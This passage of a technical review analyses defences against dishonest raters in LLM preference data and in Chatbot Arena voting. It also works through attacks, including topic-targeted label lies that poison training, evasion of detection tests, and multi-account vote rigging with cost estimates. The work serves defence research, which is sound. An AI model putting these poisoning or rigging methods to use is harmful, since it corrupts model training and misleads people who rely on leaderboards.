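RE-PO has the same ambiguity, because replacing p with 1 − p and η with 1 − η leaves the probability of every label unchanged. Cao and colleagues resolve this by starting from a model that already has sensible preferences and initially assuming that raters are right more often than not. For subjects the model knows well, this is a better starting point than the majority of the ratings.

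Questions with known answers are a third way to settle it. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the same signed trust values to rank a fixed list of items in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, and note that an older method, Crowd-BT, needed such questions to set its initial scores. They consider this a drawback because the questions cost money, but a developer who expects organised attacks may find them worth the price.

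Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that even with the right anchor, the method could still invert the feedback of honest dissenters. Even removing raters can change a dataset's apparent results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. Inverting those raters' labels would presumably have changed more.

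An attacker who exploits inversion by voting backwards is also hard to spot, because a human reviewer sees only a vote against the false claim. A safer rule would set negative trust values to zero unless the developer has confirmed with known-answer questions that the rater is reliably wrong on the same subject.

### Scoring raters by their overlapping votes

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's reliability before the language model's training begins. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), starts from comparisons that several people have judged, each voting for answer A, answer B or a tie. RGPO belongs to the same family as latent class analysis. It estimates how often each rater casts each vote, given each possible true preference. A rater's reliability score is their average chance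 of voting correctly.

RGPO then infers the most likely true preference for each comparison and drops the ones that look like ties. The rest get a weight that depends on how far the reliable raters agree:

s = 1 − H

weight = ½·( tanh(s/λ) + 1 )

H is the entropy of the votes, each weighted by the rater's reliability. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the weighted votes split evenly. Suppose raters with reliability scores of 0.8 and 0.7 choose A and a rater with 0.5 chooses B. Then A has 75% of the weighted vote, H is 0.81 and s is 0.19. At the default λ of 1, the comparison gets a weight of 0.59.

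As published, the formula gives a unanimous comparison a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one a weight of 0.5, so the split comparison still has more than half the influence of the unanimous one. This narrow range seems to help. When the team used s itself as the weight, which can fall to zero, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.54%, the same as for plain DPO. With the gentler formula, it was 38.30%.

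The team tested RGPO on MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons, and on the part of HelpSteer2 that records disagreement, with 11,824. HelpSteer2 has no rater identities. The team used each rating's position in the list instead, as though one person had given all the first ratings, another all the second ones, and so on for six positions. The baselines were DPO and two related losses, SimPO and IPO, trained on a simple average of the votes. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, without and with RGPO:

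| Dataset and loss | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.55% → 38.30% | 50.82% → 51.95% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.45% → 63.29% | 73.09% → 80.05% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.04% → 42.94% | 54.56% → 55.82% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.78% → 31.82% | 44.34% → 46.42% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.62% → 40.32% | 31.01% → 38.46% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.72% → 38.78% | 47.56% → 48.19% |

RGPO improved every figure in the table. If we also count the uncorrected win rate and Arena-Hard, a test with harder questions, it improved 32 of 36 results and slightly worsened the other four, all on Qwen.

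Training on HelpSteer2 often made the models worse, so RGPO's large gains with SimPO on this dataset came mostly from limiting that damage. Qwen scored 49.12% before any preference training, higher than all six HelpSteer2 results in its column.

Much of the benefit probably comes from dropping disputed comparisons. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for the simple average, which left about 19% fewer pairs to train on. The smaller dataset is enough to explain the drop of about 19% in training time, which Huang and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency.

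The scores are poor evidence of bad faith. On MultiPref they averaged 0.646, and Huang and colleagues found that most raters below 0.4 had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. On HelpSteer2 the six positions scored between 0.479 and 0.699. The team takes this range as a sign of real differences in rating behaviour, but it may partly reflect how the dataset's makers ordered the ratings. The team simulated no bad raters, so the results concern ordinary disagreement between people who were mostly trying to help.

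### Suspicious labels without identities

A developer who doesn't know who gave each rating can still treat individual labels as suspect. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do this with a method called R3M. It adds a correction δ to the Bradley-Terry formula for every label:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + δ )

A positive δ means that something other than quality explains the rater's choice. The loss includes a penalty of λ times the size of δ, so δ stays at zero for most labels and is nonzero only for those that strongly contradict the reward model. It follows from the published solution that each label's push is at most λ. If λ is 0.7, a label that the model gives a 5% chance has a push of 0.70 instead of 0.95.

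Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots with three kinds of bad rater. The first kind made random errors, mostly on close calls, the second gave too much weight to the end of a clip, and the third got the clearest comparisons wrong. R3M beat standard training in all but one of the 27 combinations of robot, rater and error rate. In one of the hardest settings, where the raters reversed many of the clearest comparisons, R3M raised the running robot's score from 9% to 21% of what the true reward would give.

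They also trained Llama-2 7B on two public datasets without adding label errors. R3M raised DPO's win rate against the starting model from 59.88% to 64.13% on dialogue and from 57.71% to 62.13% on summaries. It corrected 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. A simpler method that trains once, discards doubtful pairs and trains again did slightly better than R3M on summaries but worse than plain DPO on dialogue, and it took twice the computation.

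R3M would work for anonymous sessions, which have no history to score. But it can't combine evidence from different labels, so it treats fifty mildly odd votes from one account the same as one mildly odd vote from each of fifty people. In the first case, RE-PO would gradually lower its estimate of the account's reliability.

R3M is theoretically guaranteed to recover the true reward only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If attackers always supply 5% of the ratings, this condition fails no matter how much data the developer collects.

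### A rater who lies about one topic

None of these papers tests a rater who is honest except on one target topic. RE-PO and TriTrust-PBRL both describe a rater with a single number, so they would probably trust such a rater on the target topic too.

Suppose an attacker submits 100 ratings, rating 95 ordinary pairs honestly and using the other five to promote a false claim about an obscure company. The model has no information about the company, so it gives each of the five labels a probability of p = 0.5 of being right. RE-PO's formula then reduces to w = η, so the attacker's estimated reliability is the same as if he had submitted only the honest ratings.

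If that reliability is 0.95, each lie has a push of 0.45, compared with 0.50 under plain DPO, so the defence removes only a tenth of that push. The invented animal in Hilel and colleagues' experiments is the same kind of target, because the model has no earlier knowledge that contradicts the lie.

The method reduces the effect of lies about familiar subjects more. If the model gives the false label a 5% chance, w is 0.50 and the push is 0.45 instead of 0.95. Even then, the five lies lower the attacker's average by only about 0.02, and he can keep voting.

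In the closest experiment, from the TriTrust-PBRL paper, Hosseini and colleagues made one of four raters act as an adversary on a random 25% or 50% of comparisons and answer honestly on the rest. The method's trust in that rater settled slightly above zero at 25% and at about zero at 50%, and it found the correct ranking in every run. But the lies fell on random pairs, so honest raters' votes on similar pairs could cancel them. When all the lies concern one topic, there may be few honest votes on similar pairs. An attacker who lies 5% of the time would also be trusted much more than one who lies 25% of the time.

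Hosseini and colleagues leave trust that depends on context to future work. Scoring each rater separately by topic could help, but it would leave fewer ratings behind each score. The attacker in the example would have only five ratings on his target topic, and no honest ones to compare them with. A fixed score may also misjudge honest raters over time. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could shift a rater's judgements, and could shift many raters' in the same direction, but they have not yet tested this.

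RGPO is better placed to resist selective lying because other people judge the same pair. Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 lies about which of two answers is better, and three honest raters with reliabilities of 0.8 vote for the other answer. The liar's vote alone would give the false answer odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. The other three votes give odds of 64 to 1 against it, which reduces its chance to 12%. This protection lasts only while honest raters outweigh attackers on the targeted pairs.

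R3M offers little help on obscure topics. It limits a label's influence only when the label strongly contradicts the model's prediction. The model has no strong prediction about an unknown company, so the limit doesn't apply to a label that favors a lie about it.

Another approach limits how much damage any set of labels could do, without trying to find the attackers. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out that earlier work on robust preference training mainly dealt with random noise or shifts in people's preferences, not with labels an attacker chooses to reverse. For each pair, they calculate how far reversing the label would shift the training update. The size of this shift depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one won, so an attacker can't change it by reversing the label. One version removes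 the K pairs with the largest possible shift, and a softer version down-weights them.

The method has a proven limit on how far any K reversed labels can move the model, even if all of them concern the same topic. The proof covers a simplified type of model, and the developer has to guess K. The method also discards many honest ratings on pairs where the two answers differ most, which are often the most informative. Because the limit applies to the model as a whole, a change too small to matter overall might still plant one false claim.

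### When the model is already partly poisoned

RE-PO uses the model's predictions as evidence about raters, so errors in those predictions cause errors in the raters' scores. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. They saw no sign of this in their experiments, but all of them began with well-trained models. None of the other papers tests a poisoned starting model either.

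RE-PO strengthens whichever side supplies most of the ratings on a topic. If everyone who rates a disputed claim has a reliability of 0.9, and 70% of the ratings favour the false version, plain DPO would settle at a 70% preference for the false version if nothing else held it back. RE-PO allows for one label in ten being wrong, so its preference p for the false version would satisfy 0.9·p + 0.1·(1 − p) = 0.7, which makes p 75%. If only 30% of the ratings favoured the false version, RE-PO would settle at 25% instead of 30%.

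The reliability scores then move the same way. With the model at 75%, each false label has a w of 0.96 and each honest one a w of 0.75. The attackers' averages rise with every vote on the topic, while the scores of people who try to correct the error fall. If those people rate little else, the model will soon discount their corrections. The gaslight trolls defeated the SafetyMix filters in the same way, except that here the error can build up during training and carry over into the next round.

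A developer could break the loop by taking p from an earlier model that was not trained on the new ratings, so the attackers could not raise their own scores by changing the model. But an earlier model has no data on events after its training, so it would not protect against false claims about recent news. For those claims, the developer would need trusted people to rate some of the same pairs.

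## Chatbot Arena's test for repetitive and meaningless users

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. They can also declare a tie or say that both answers are bad, and they learn the models' names only after voting. The site uses these votes to rank the models. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site works and includes a statistical test for users whose votes look suspicious.

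Arena's test needs several people to have compared the same two models, even if they asked different questions, whereas latent class analysis and RGPO need several people to rate the same item. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on about 50 models. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so each pair had nearly 200 votes on average.

Bad votes that get past Chatbot Arena's filter can affect models as well as rankings. The votes are pairwise preferences, the kind of data used to train reward models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, note that open voting sites have helped researchers train and evaluate reward models. *CHARM* (2025) uses the leaderboard's scores to recalibrate reward models that overrate some chatbots' answers.

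### From one vote to a suspicious user

The test treats each IP address as one user. It numbers the models, so that every pair has a fixed first and second model, and records a vote as 1 if the user preferred the second and 0 if the user preferred the first. It then calculates a p-value for each new vote:

p = (1 + past votes on this pair at least as high as the new one) / (1 + all past votes on this pair)

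A small p-value means that few earlier visitors voted the same way. If the user votes like everyone else, p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and the same holds for any other value. One unusual vote proves little, so the test combines all of a user's votes by a method of the statistician Ronald Fisher:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

Each unusual vote makes M larger. The test flags the user if M passes a chi-squared cut-off that rises with the number of votes j.

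The test checks M at five random moments between a user's first and hundredth vote. The timing is random because users who knew it could behave well just before each check. Five checks give the test five chances to flag an innocent person, so each check uses a fifth of the permitted error rate, or 2% if the overall rate is 10%.

Suppose a user has cast three votes, each on a pair with 199 earlier votes:

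| Vote | User's choice | Past votes for the second model | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second model | 19 of 199 | 20/200 = 0.10 |
| 2 | Second model | 39 of 199 | 40/200 = 0.20 |
| 3 | First model | 120 of 199 | 200/200 = 1 |

M is −2 × (ln 0.10 + ln 0.20 + ln 1), or 7.8. The cut-off for three votes at the 0.1 level is 15.0, so the test doesn't flag this user. If the third vote had also gone to a second model that only 9 of 199 people had preferred, its p-value would have been 0.05 and M 13.8, still below the cut-off.

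The third vote in the table has a p-value of 1 because every past vote is at least 0. Under the published formula, a vote for the first model can therefore never count against a user, however unpopular that model is. Fisher's method also assumes that an honest user's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But votes for one model or the other can produce only two p-values per pair, one of which is always 1, so M stays far too low.

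Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the stronger model won 67% of the Arena votes that picked a winner. For a rough calculation, suppose votes on every pair split two to one and the more popular model comes second in half the pairs. After 100 votes, an honest user would have an M of about 64, a random voter 75, and a user who always chose the less popular model 110. The cut-off is 243, so the test would flag none of them.

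Counting how often a user sides with the majority would work better in this example. Over 100 votes, an honest user would side with the majority about 67 times and a random voter about 50 times. Flagging everyone below 57 would catch about 90% of random voters and under 2% of honest users. With 20 votes, flagging everyone below nine would catch only a quarter of random voters.

Few users vote that many times. The January 2024 figures average fewer than three votes per user. Someone who casts three votes and leaves has a 14% chance of reaching at least one of the five random checks.

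### What 50 hand-picked users showed

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 users. They picked 25 by hand whose prompts were highly repetitive or meaningless, such as people who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text. The other 25 were a random sample of users with at least 50 votes whose prompts looked normal. At the 0.1 level, the results were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
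|---|---|---|---|
| Bad users | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The paper reports a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60–70%, but the percentages in its table are shares of the users the test flagged or did not flag. Of the 14 flagged users, 13 (93%) were bad, and of the 36 others, 24 (67%) were normal. A true positive rate is normally the share of all bad users that a test flags, which here is 13 of 25, or 52%. The false positive rate is 1 of 25 normal users, or 4%.

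The test misses nearly half of the bad users but rarely flags a normal one, according to the corrected figures. Chiang and colleagues found that the missed users behaved abnormally only some of the time, which made them harder to detect.

It is hard to see how the published formula caught as many as 13 users. Either their votes were far more lopsided than random clicking would produce, or the team's code differed from the formula. Anyone reusing the test should first run it on simulated honest and random voters.

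Fifty users are also too few for precise rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 72% for detection and from 0.1% to 20% for false positives. The team found the bad users by reading their prompts, so that group would not have included people who ask sensible questions but vote without reading the answers, or people who vote strategically. The normal group left out occasional visitors, who make up most of the site's users.

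Chiang and colleagues describe the test as a first step and their application of it as heuristic. They also tried variants of a more rigorous approach that accounts for the dependence between a user's p-values, but these had too little statistical power.

### When only 2% of users are bad

Half the users in the evaluation were bad, a much higher proportion than a real website is likely to have. The base rate largely determines what a flag means:

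share of flagged users who are bad = b·d / ( b·d + (1 − b)·f )

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Take 10,000 users, of whom 2%, or 200, are bad. The test catches 52% of them, or 104. It also flags 4% of the 9,800 honest users, or 392. Only 104 of the 496 flagged users are bad, about one in five. The same test gives very different results at other base rates:

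| Base rate of bad users | Share of flagged users who are bad |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 6% |

Nobody has published what share of Arena's users are bad. The small sample also makes the result uncertain. If 2% of users are bad, combining the extremes of the two confidence intervals puts the share of flagged users who are bad anywhere between 3% and 94%.

A ban is hard to justify when four out of five people it hits are honest. A reduced weight achieves nearly as much. If all 10,000 users cast the same number of votes, the bad users' share of the total weight would be:

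| Treatment of flagged users | Bad users' share of the weight |
|---|---|
| Full weight | 2.0% |
| Weight of 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Weight of 0.1 | 1.1% |
| Ban | 1.0% |

Most of the remaining harm comes from the 96 bad users the test missed, and no penalty for flagged users can reduce that harm. A weight of 0.1 also harms flagged honest users less than a ban would. They can keep using the site, and the operator can restore their full weight if their later votes look normal. After a ban, the operator can't collect more evidence about the user, and an attacker learns which account to replace.

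A developer who still wants to ban people automatically needs a much stricter threshold. If 2% of users are bad and nine out of ten flagged users must be bad, the test could flag only about one honest user in 850, even if it still caught 52% of the bad ones. A stricter threshold would catch fewer bad users, so the false positive rate would have to be even lower. Confirming a rate of one in 850 would take about 2,500 known honest users with no false alarms, but the evaluation had 25 known honest users.

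Arena could also replace the threshold with a graded weight for each voter. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates a reliability θ for every voter together with the models' scores, using the same formula as TriTrust-PBRL. In both methods, a negative θ marks a voter who tends to reverse the overall ranking. *am-ELO* makes all the θ values add up to 1 to determine whether voters with positive or negative values are the honest ones. This assumes that most voters are responsible.

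The team tested this on 33,000 Arena conversations from 13,000 IP addresses, then replaced some voters' answers with random votes, constant ties, reversed votes or a mixture. Treating everyone with a negative θ as a bad voter gave an F1 score of about 90%, and a slightly higher threshold gave up to 95%. (F1 combines the share of bad voters caught with the share of flagged voters who are bad.) On the real votes, the method predicted winners only slightly better than ordinary scores, with an AUC of 0.758 against 0.749, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

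These results apply to only 42 voters, who cast 4,321 votes, because the team excluded everyone with fewer than 50 votes. A graded weight makes better use of a long voting record than a pass-or-fail result does, but the thousands of visitors who vote once or twice have no such record.

### Repeated prompts and ratings that don't fit

Arena's statistical test uses only votes, not text. A person who types "hi" a hundred times and votes like everyone else would pass it, although two replies to "hi" reveal little about the models. Yet Chiang and colleagues recognised all 25 bad users from their prompts. A program that counted repeated prompts could probably have caught many of them before a pattern appeared in their votes. The vote test is most useful for people whose prompts look normal, but the evaluation didn't include any bad users of that kind.

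Arena has used a separate filter for repeated prompts since July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The site counts how often each unique prompt appears, treats the most frequent 0.5% as over-represented, and keeps only a limited number of votes on each of those prompts. This removes about 10% of all votes.

The filter discards individual votes without scoring the users who cast them. Honest visitors who typed a popular riddle lose that vote, but their other votes keep their full weight. The filter needs no account history or base rate, so it would work equally well for anonymous chatbot sessions. Its main weakness is probably that users can evade it by rewording a prompt. It relies on hashes, short codes calculated from the text, and an ordinary hash changes completely when someone adds a single letter. Cloudmark's fingerprints were designed to survive such small changes.

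Repetition can also strengthen the evidence from votes. Suppose bad users are ten times as likely as honest ones to keep sending the same prompt, regardless of how either group votes. If 2% of users are bad, a user flagged for their votes has a 21% chance of being bad. If that user also repeats prompts, the chance rises to 73%, so two weak signals together can justify a much lower weight than either would alone.

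Arena's other filters check whether a conversation suits the ranking. One uses a language model to find prompts that try to make the models reveal their names, since a voter who knows the names may vote by reputation. This filter catches less than 4% of votes. In September 2025, Arena also began removing picture requests from rankings of models that could only reply in text. Votes on these requests may be sincere, but they reveal little about how well a model writes.

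None of these filters checks whether the vote fits the conversation, for example whether someone praised an answer that plainly failed to do what they asked. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which uses models to decide which labels to trust among 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. They trained one reward model only on labels that people had carefully checked. The procedure keeps a pair's original label if both this model and either another reward model or a group of AI judges agree with it. When the models contradict the label, the procedure can reverse it.

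The team reports 86% agreement on the labels it kept and 92% on those it reversed. Over 99% of the pairs contained AI-written prompts or answers, and the method scores each label separately, with no record of who gave it. The results therefore show that models can often detect a label that doesn't fit its conversation, but the method hasn't been tested for finding untrustworthy people.

A developer could turn it into a trust score by counting how many of a user's ratings the models would reverse. The SafetyMix filters worked similarly, but used a classifier trained partly on the trolls' own labels.

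Conversations where no preference is clearly right should not count towards such a score, just as Cloudmark's contested newsletters should not. The Skywork team found many of these conversations, including some where the user asked a vague question and both answers asked what the user meant, in slightly different words.

### How much honest people disagree

The vote test and the models' check both use disagreement as a warning sign. Zhao and colleagues examined how well this works on Arena. They distinguish apathetic votes, which people cast without caring about the answer, from arbitrary ones, which sincere people cast on questions with no clear answer, but the two kinds look the same in the data.

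To measure the damage from apathy, they took 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models, replaced some with random votes and recalculated the ranking. They followed three models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved by five places. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes, then rose to five places above its original rank with 10%. Random votes pull every model's win rate towards 50%, so a rate of 67% becomes 65%. With enough data, the order should barely change. These moves are probably due to chance in a small dataset, since the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes.

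The top of a ranking can be just as fragile without any bad voters. Removing less than 0.3% of the ratings changes the leading model on most platforms, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. Deliberate votes for one model are more dangerous than random ones. About a thousand such votes were enough to change a simulated ranking in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025).

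To study arbitrary votes, Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates who cared about the subject. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. They compared four models' answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, and judged the thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style separately.

Even so, their agreement was low. The team measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across the 20 combinations of models and criteria. With two equally common choices, a kappa of 0.27 would mean that two raters agreed about 64% of the time. A filter that removed people for disagreeing with the others could easily have removed any of these four.

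Agreement is higher when the models differ more in quality and the questions have clearer answers. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge 160 Arena comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, using a search engine to check facts. The students agreed with each other on 79% to 90% of the comparisons and with the original voters on 73% to 83%. The team attributed most of the disagreement among students to questions with no single right answer, and the extra disagreement with the original voters to factual errors those voters had missed.

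A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. If honest voters go against the majority a third of the time and random voters do so half the time, a vote against the majority is only 1.5 times as likely to come from a random voter. If 2% of voters are random, one such vote raises the chance that the voter is random to 3%, and ten in a row raise it to 54%. When honest voters split evenly on a question, disagreement is not evidence of bad faith.

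Honest voters' standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the same voters became harsher. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

This drift matters for a test that judges users against past votes. A newcomer in 2024 who often voted "both are bad" could look abnormal next to voters from 2023, even if other people were voting the same way that month. A thumbs-down in a chatbot is also an absolute verdict, so it probably drifts too. The remedy is to compare users with others who voted at about the same time. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes seen on other pairs, the average trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month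 to 0.19.

Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing users' overall rankings of the models instead of their individual votes. People who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall. The method needs many votes from each person, and an attacker could evade it by voting honestly on most models and lying about one.

They also suggest asking people for a short written reason for their vote. This might make an apathetic user think harder or skip the vote, and it would give the developer something to compare with the conversation. But fewer people would vote, and a written reason is weaker evidence of effort now that chatbots can produce one in seconds.

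### Arena's current policy

In May 2025, the site, then called LMArena, published a list of its safeguards (LMArena, 2025). The list included the 2024 test for malicious users, two bot-detection services, a daily limit on votes per IP address and the removal of very common prompts. The site also delayed new rankings so that staff could deal with problems by hand.

In September 2025, Chatbot Arena added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. According to the changelog, these votes are arbitrary and don't reflect the quality of the answers. Removing them gives them a weight of zero, the harshest treatment short of a ban. The entry doesn't give the threshold, the method or the number of people affected, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter is a new version of the 2024 test. The word "arbitrary" is worrying in light of the findings of Zhao and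 colleagues, because sincere votes on open questions can look arbitrary too.

In January 2026, the site, now named Arena, began applying its identity and quality filters more consistently, and the rankings changed very little. This suggests the rankings don't depend heavily on how the filters treat borderline votes, though it doesn't show that the filters remove the right people.

Arena has also corrected for some careless voting without removing anyone. In 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models, and voters tended to favour the answer on the left. Arena added a term to its Bradley-Terry model to estimate the average effect of this bias and subtract it from the scores. This works when many people share the same small bias, and Arena doesn't have to decide which of them are untrustworthy.

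Arena no longer lists safeguards against suspicious voters in the newer versions of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, and *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which was online in October 2026. The filters may well still be running, since the changelog records no removal. In its *FAQ*, Arena invites people to vote as often as they like and says it counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous.

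When Arena tests an unreleased model, it shares conversation data with the developer to help improve the model. The policy doesn't specify whether Arena first removes the votes that its filters reject. If Arena leaves them in, a developer who trains on the data needs its own filter, and to build one it would need a persistent identifier for each voter. Arena could supply a random code in place of the IP address, or attach its own trust score to each vote and let the developer choose how much weight to give the vote.

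## What it costs to spread votes over many accounts

Chatbot Arena tests for malicious users by examining each visitor's own votes, so an attacker can weaken the test by spreading votes over many accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written by Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and colleagues with Arena's developers, gives the most explicit public estimate of what this would cost. The researchers found that attackers could recognise the anonymous models well enough to vote for a chosen one, and they warned Arena in August 2024. They tested the attack only on a simulated leaderboard built from 1.67 million past votes, and Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the real one.

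The simulated attacker voted only when he believed his chosen model was one of the two on screen. In the attack on first place, that happened for about 1.5% of the prompts he sent to the site.

| Goal | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd place to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th place to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| From 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

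Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had received fewer honest votes.

### The cost formula

The total cost of an attack has three parts:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price per account + N × price per action + fixed cost

N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number each account can take. The brackets mean that the result is rounded up to a whole number of accounts. The fixed cost, which the team put at $440 at most, covers the preparation needed to recognise the models.

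With no defences, a single account could do everything and each action would cost almost nothing, so the $440 would be nearly the whole bill. Arena already had bot detection and other safeguards, which made a real attack more expensive. The table shows how four defences would affect the attack on first place, with 45,000 interactions and a limit of 100 per account:

| Defence | What it raises | Effect on the attack |
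|---|---|---|
| Login | Price per account | Each extra dollar per account adds $450 |
| Rate limit | Number of accounts | Halving the limit raises the number from 450 to 900 |
| CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots | Price per action | Each extra cent per action adds $450 |
| Down-weighting reused prompts | Price per action | About $2.20 per new prompt, or $99,000 in total |

Requiring login is a small burden for honest people, because most already have an email address or a phone number. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

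The team suggests basing rate limits on how much honest people use the site, for example by setting the limit at the median. In the data behind the simulation, 477,322 users cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so fewer than a third can have cast more than ten. A limit of ten would raise the number of accounts an attacker needs to 4,500 and leave most users unaffected. But it would prevent anyone from building a long record, which trust scores depend on.

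The formula treats m as a total for each account, but many sites set daily limits. A limit of 100 votes a day slows an account without capping its total, so 15 accounts can cast as many votes in 30 days as 450 accounts can in one day. A site that relies on a daily limit therefore has to detect an attack while it is still under way.

Down-weighting reused prompts has the largest effect in the table because the attacker has to prepare separately for each new prompt. The $99,000 figure is for a rule that covers every prompt sent to the site. If the rule covered only prompts that led to a vote, the extra cost would be about $1,500. The cost would also be lower for a model that is easy to recognise without preparation. The filter Arena introduced in July 2025 is much milder because it limits votes only on the most common prompts.

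### Two tests for dishonest voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that no test could stop an attacker who can hire enough people to vote. They therefore measured how many dishonest votes an account could cast before a test flagged it. This number works like m in the cost formula, but it limits only accounts that vote strangely, so honest people can keep voting.

The first test compares a user's votes with normal voting:

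T = −2 × (ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂) + … + ln P(xₙ))

P(x) is the chance that an honest user would cast the vote x, estimated from past votes. The test then simulates many honest users and flags the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a T at least as high. Because the cut-off comes from simulation, this test avoids the flaw in Arena's published formula.

Suppose honest users choose the more popular model in two out of three comparisons. Each vote for the favourite then adds 0.81 to T, and each vote against it adds 2.20. After 100 votes, an honest user has a T of about 127 and a random voter about 150. The test would flag over 80% of random voters after 100 votes, but only about 13% after 20 and 5% after ten. Spreading votes over more accounts therefore weakens the test even if the attacker makes no effort to look honest.

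In the team's experiment, the test identified an attacker who always voted for his chosen model and voted at random when it wasn't there. It detected him mainly through his random votes, because the chosen model rarely appeared. An attacker who followed Arena's public ranking in those other comparisons easily passed. In the example above, someone who always chose the favourite would have a T of only 81, and the test flags only high values. A developer could also flag suspiciously low values, but this would not catch an attacker who chose the favourite about as often as honest users do.

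The second test turns the imitation into evidence. The site publishes slightly altered scores and keeps the true ones to itself. Honest visitors judge the answers in front of them, so their votes should still match the true scores, while an imitator's votes will match the altered ones. For each vote, the test calculates:

ratio = P(vote under the altered scores) / P(vote under the true scores)

It then multiplies the ratios for all of a user's votes, and a high product suggests an imitator. If both sets of probabilities are right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test catches more imitators at the same false positive rate.

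Suppose model A really beats model B 60% of the time, but the altered scores put the figure at 40%. A vote for B then has a ratio of 1.5, and a vote for A has a ratio of 0.67. After 50 votes on pairs like this, an imitator would typically have a combined ratio of about 58. If 2% of users are imitators, the chance that this user is an imitator rises from 2% to 54%. That justifies giving the user's votes less weight, but hardly justifies a ban.

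The published formula for these probabilities multiplies together a model's chances against every other model on the site, although each vote compares only two models. Anyone reusing the test should instead use the chance for the pair shown, as this example does.

In the experiment, the second test caught imitators whom the first had missed, and it caught more of them as the team added more noise to the scores. But more noise also moved models further from their true places in the ranking. This is a serious drawback for a site whose main product is a ranking, especially near the top, where small score differences decide the order and readers care most about it. Arena has also released vote data from which anyone can calculate the true scores. For the test to work, it would have to delay or stop those releases, making the leaderboard harder for outsiders to check.

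### Hundreds of votes

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker could manage with far fewer interactions. Arena calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote between two models also slightly shifts the scores of the others. An attacker can therefore use every comparison, not just the 1% or so that include his chosen model.

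The team simulated this on about 1.7 million past votes and concluded that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's ranking. The gain is probably about one place, because 5,000 votes raised the average rank of the chosen models from 92nd to 87th, and 20,000 raised it to 82nd. Stronger models gained much less. In another test on 22 models, many near the top, the average gain was about two places. Even so, at 100 votes per account, 500 votes require five accounts and 5,000 require 50, compared with 450 in the earlier example.

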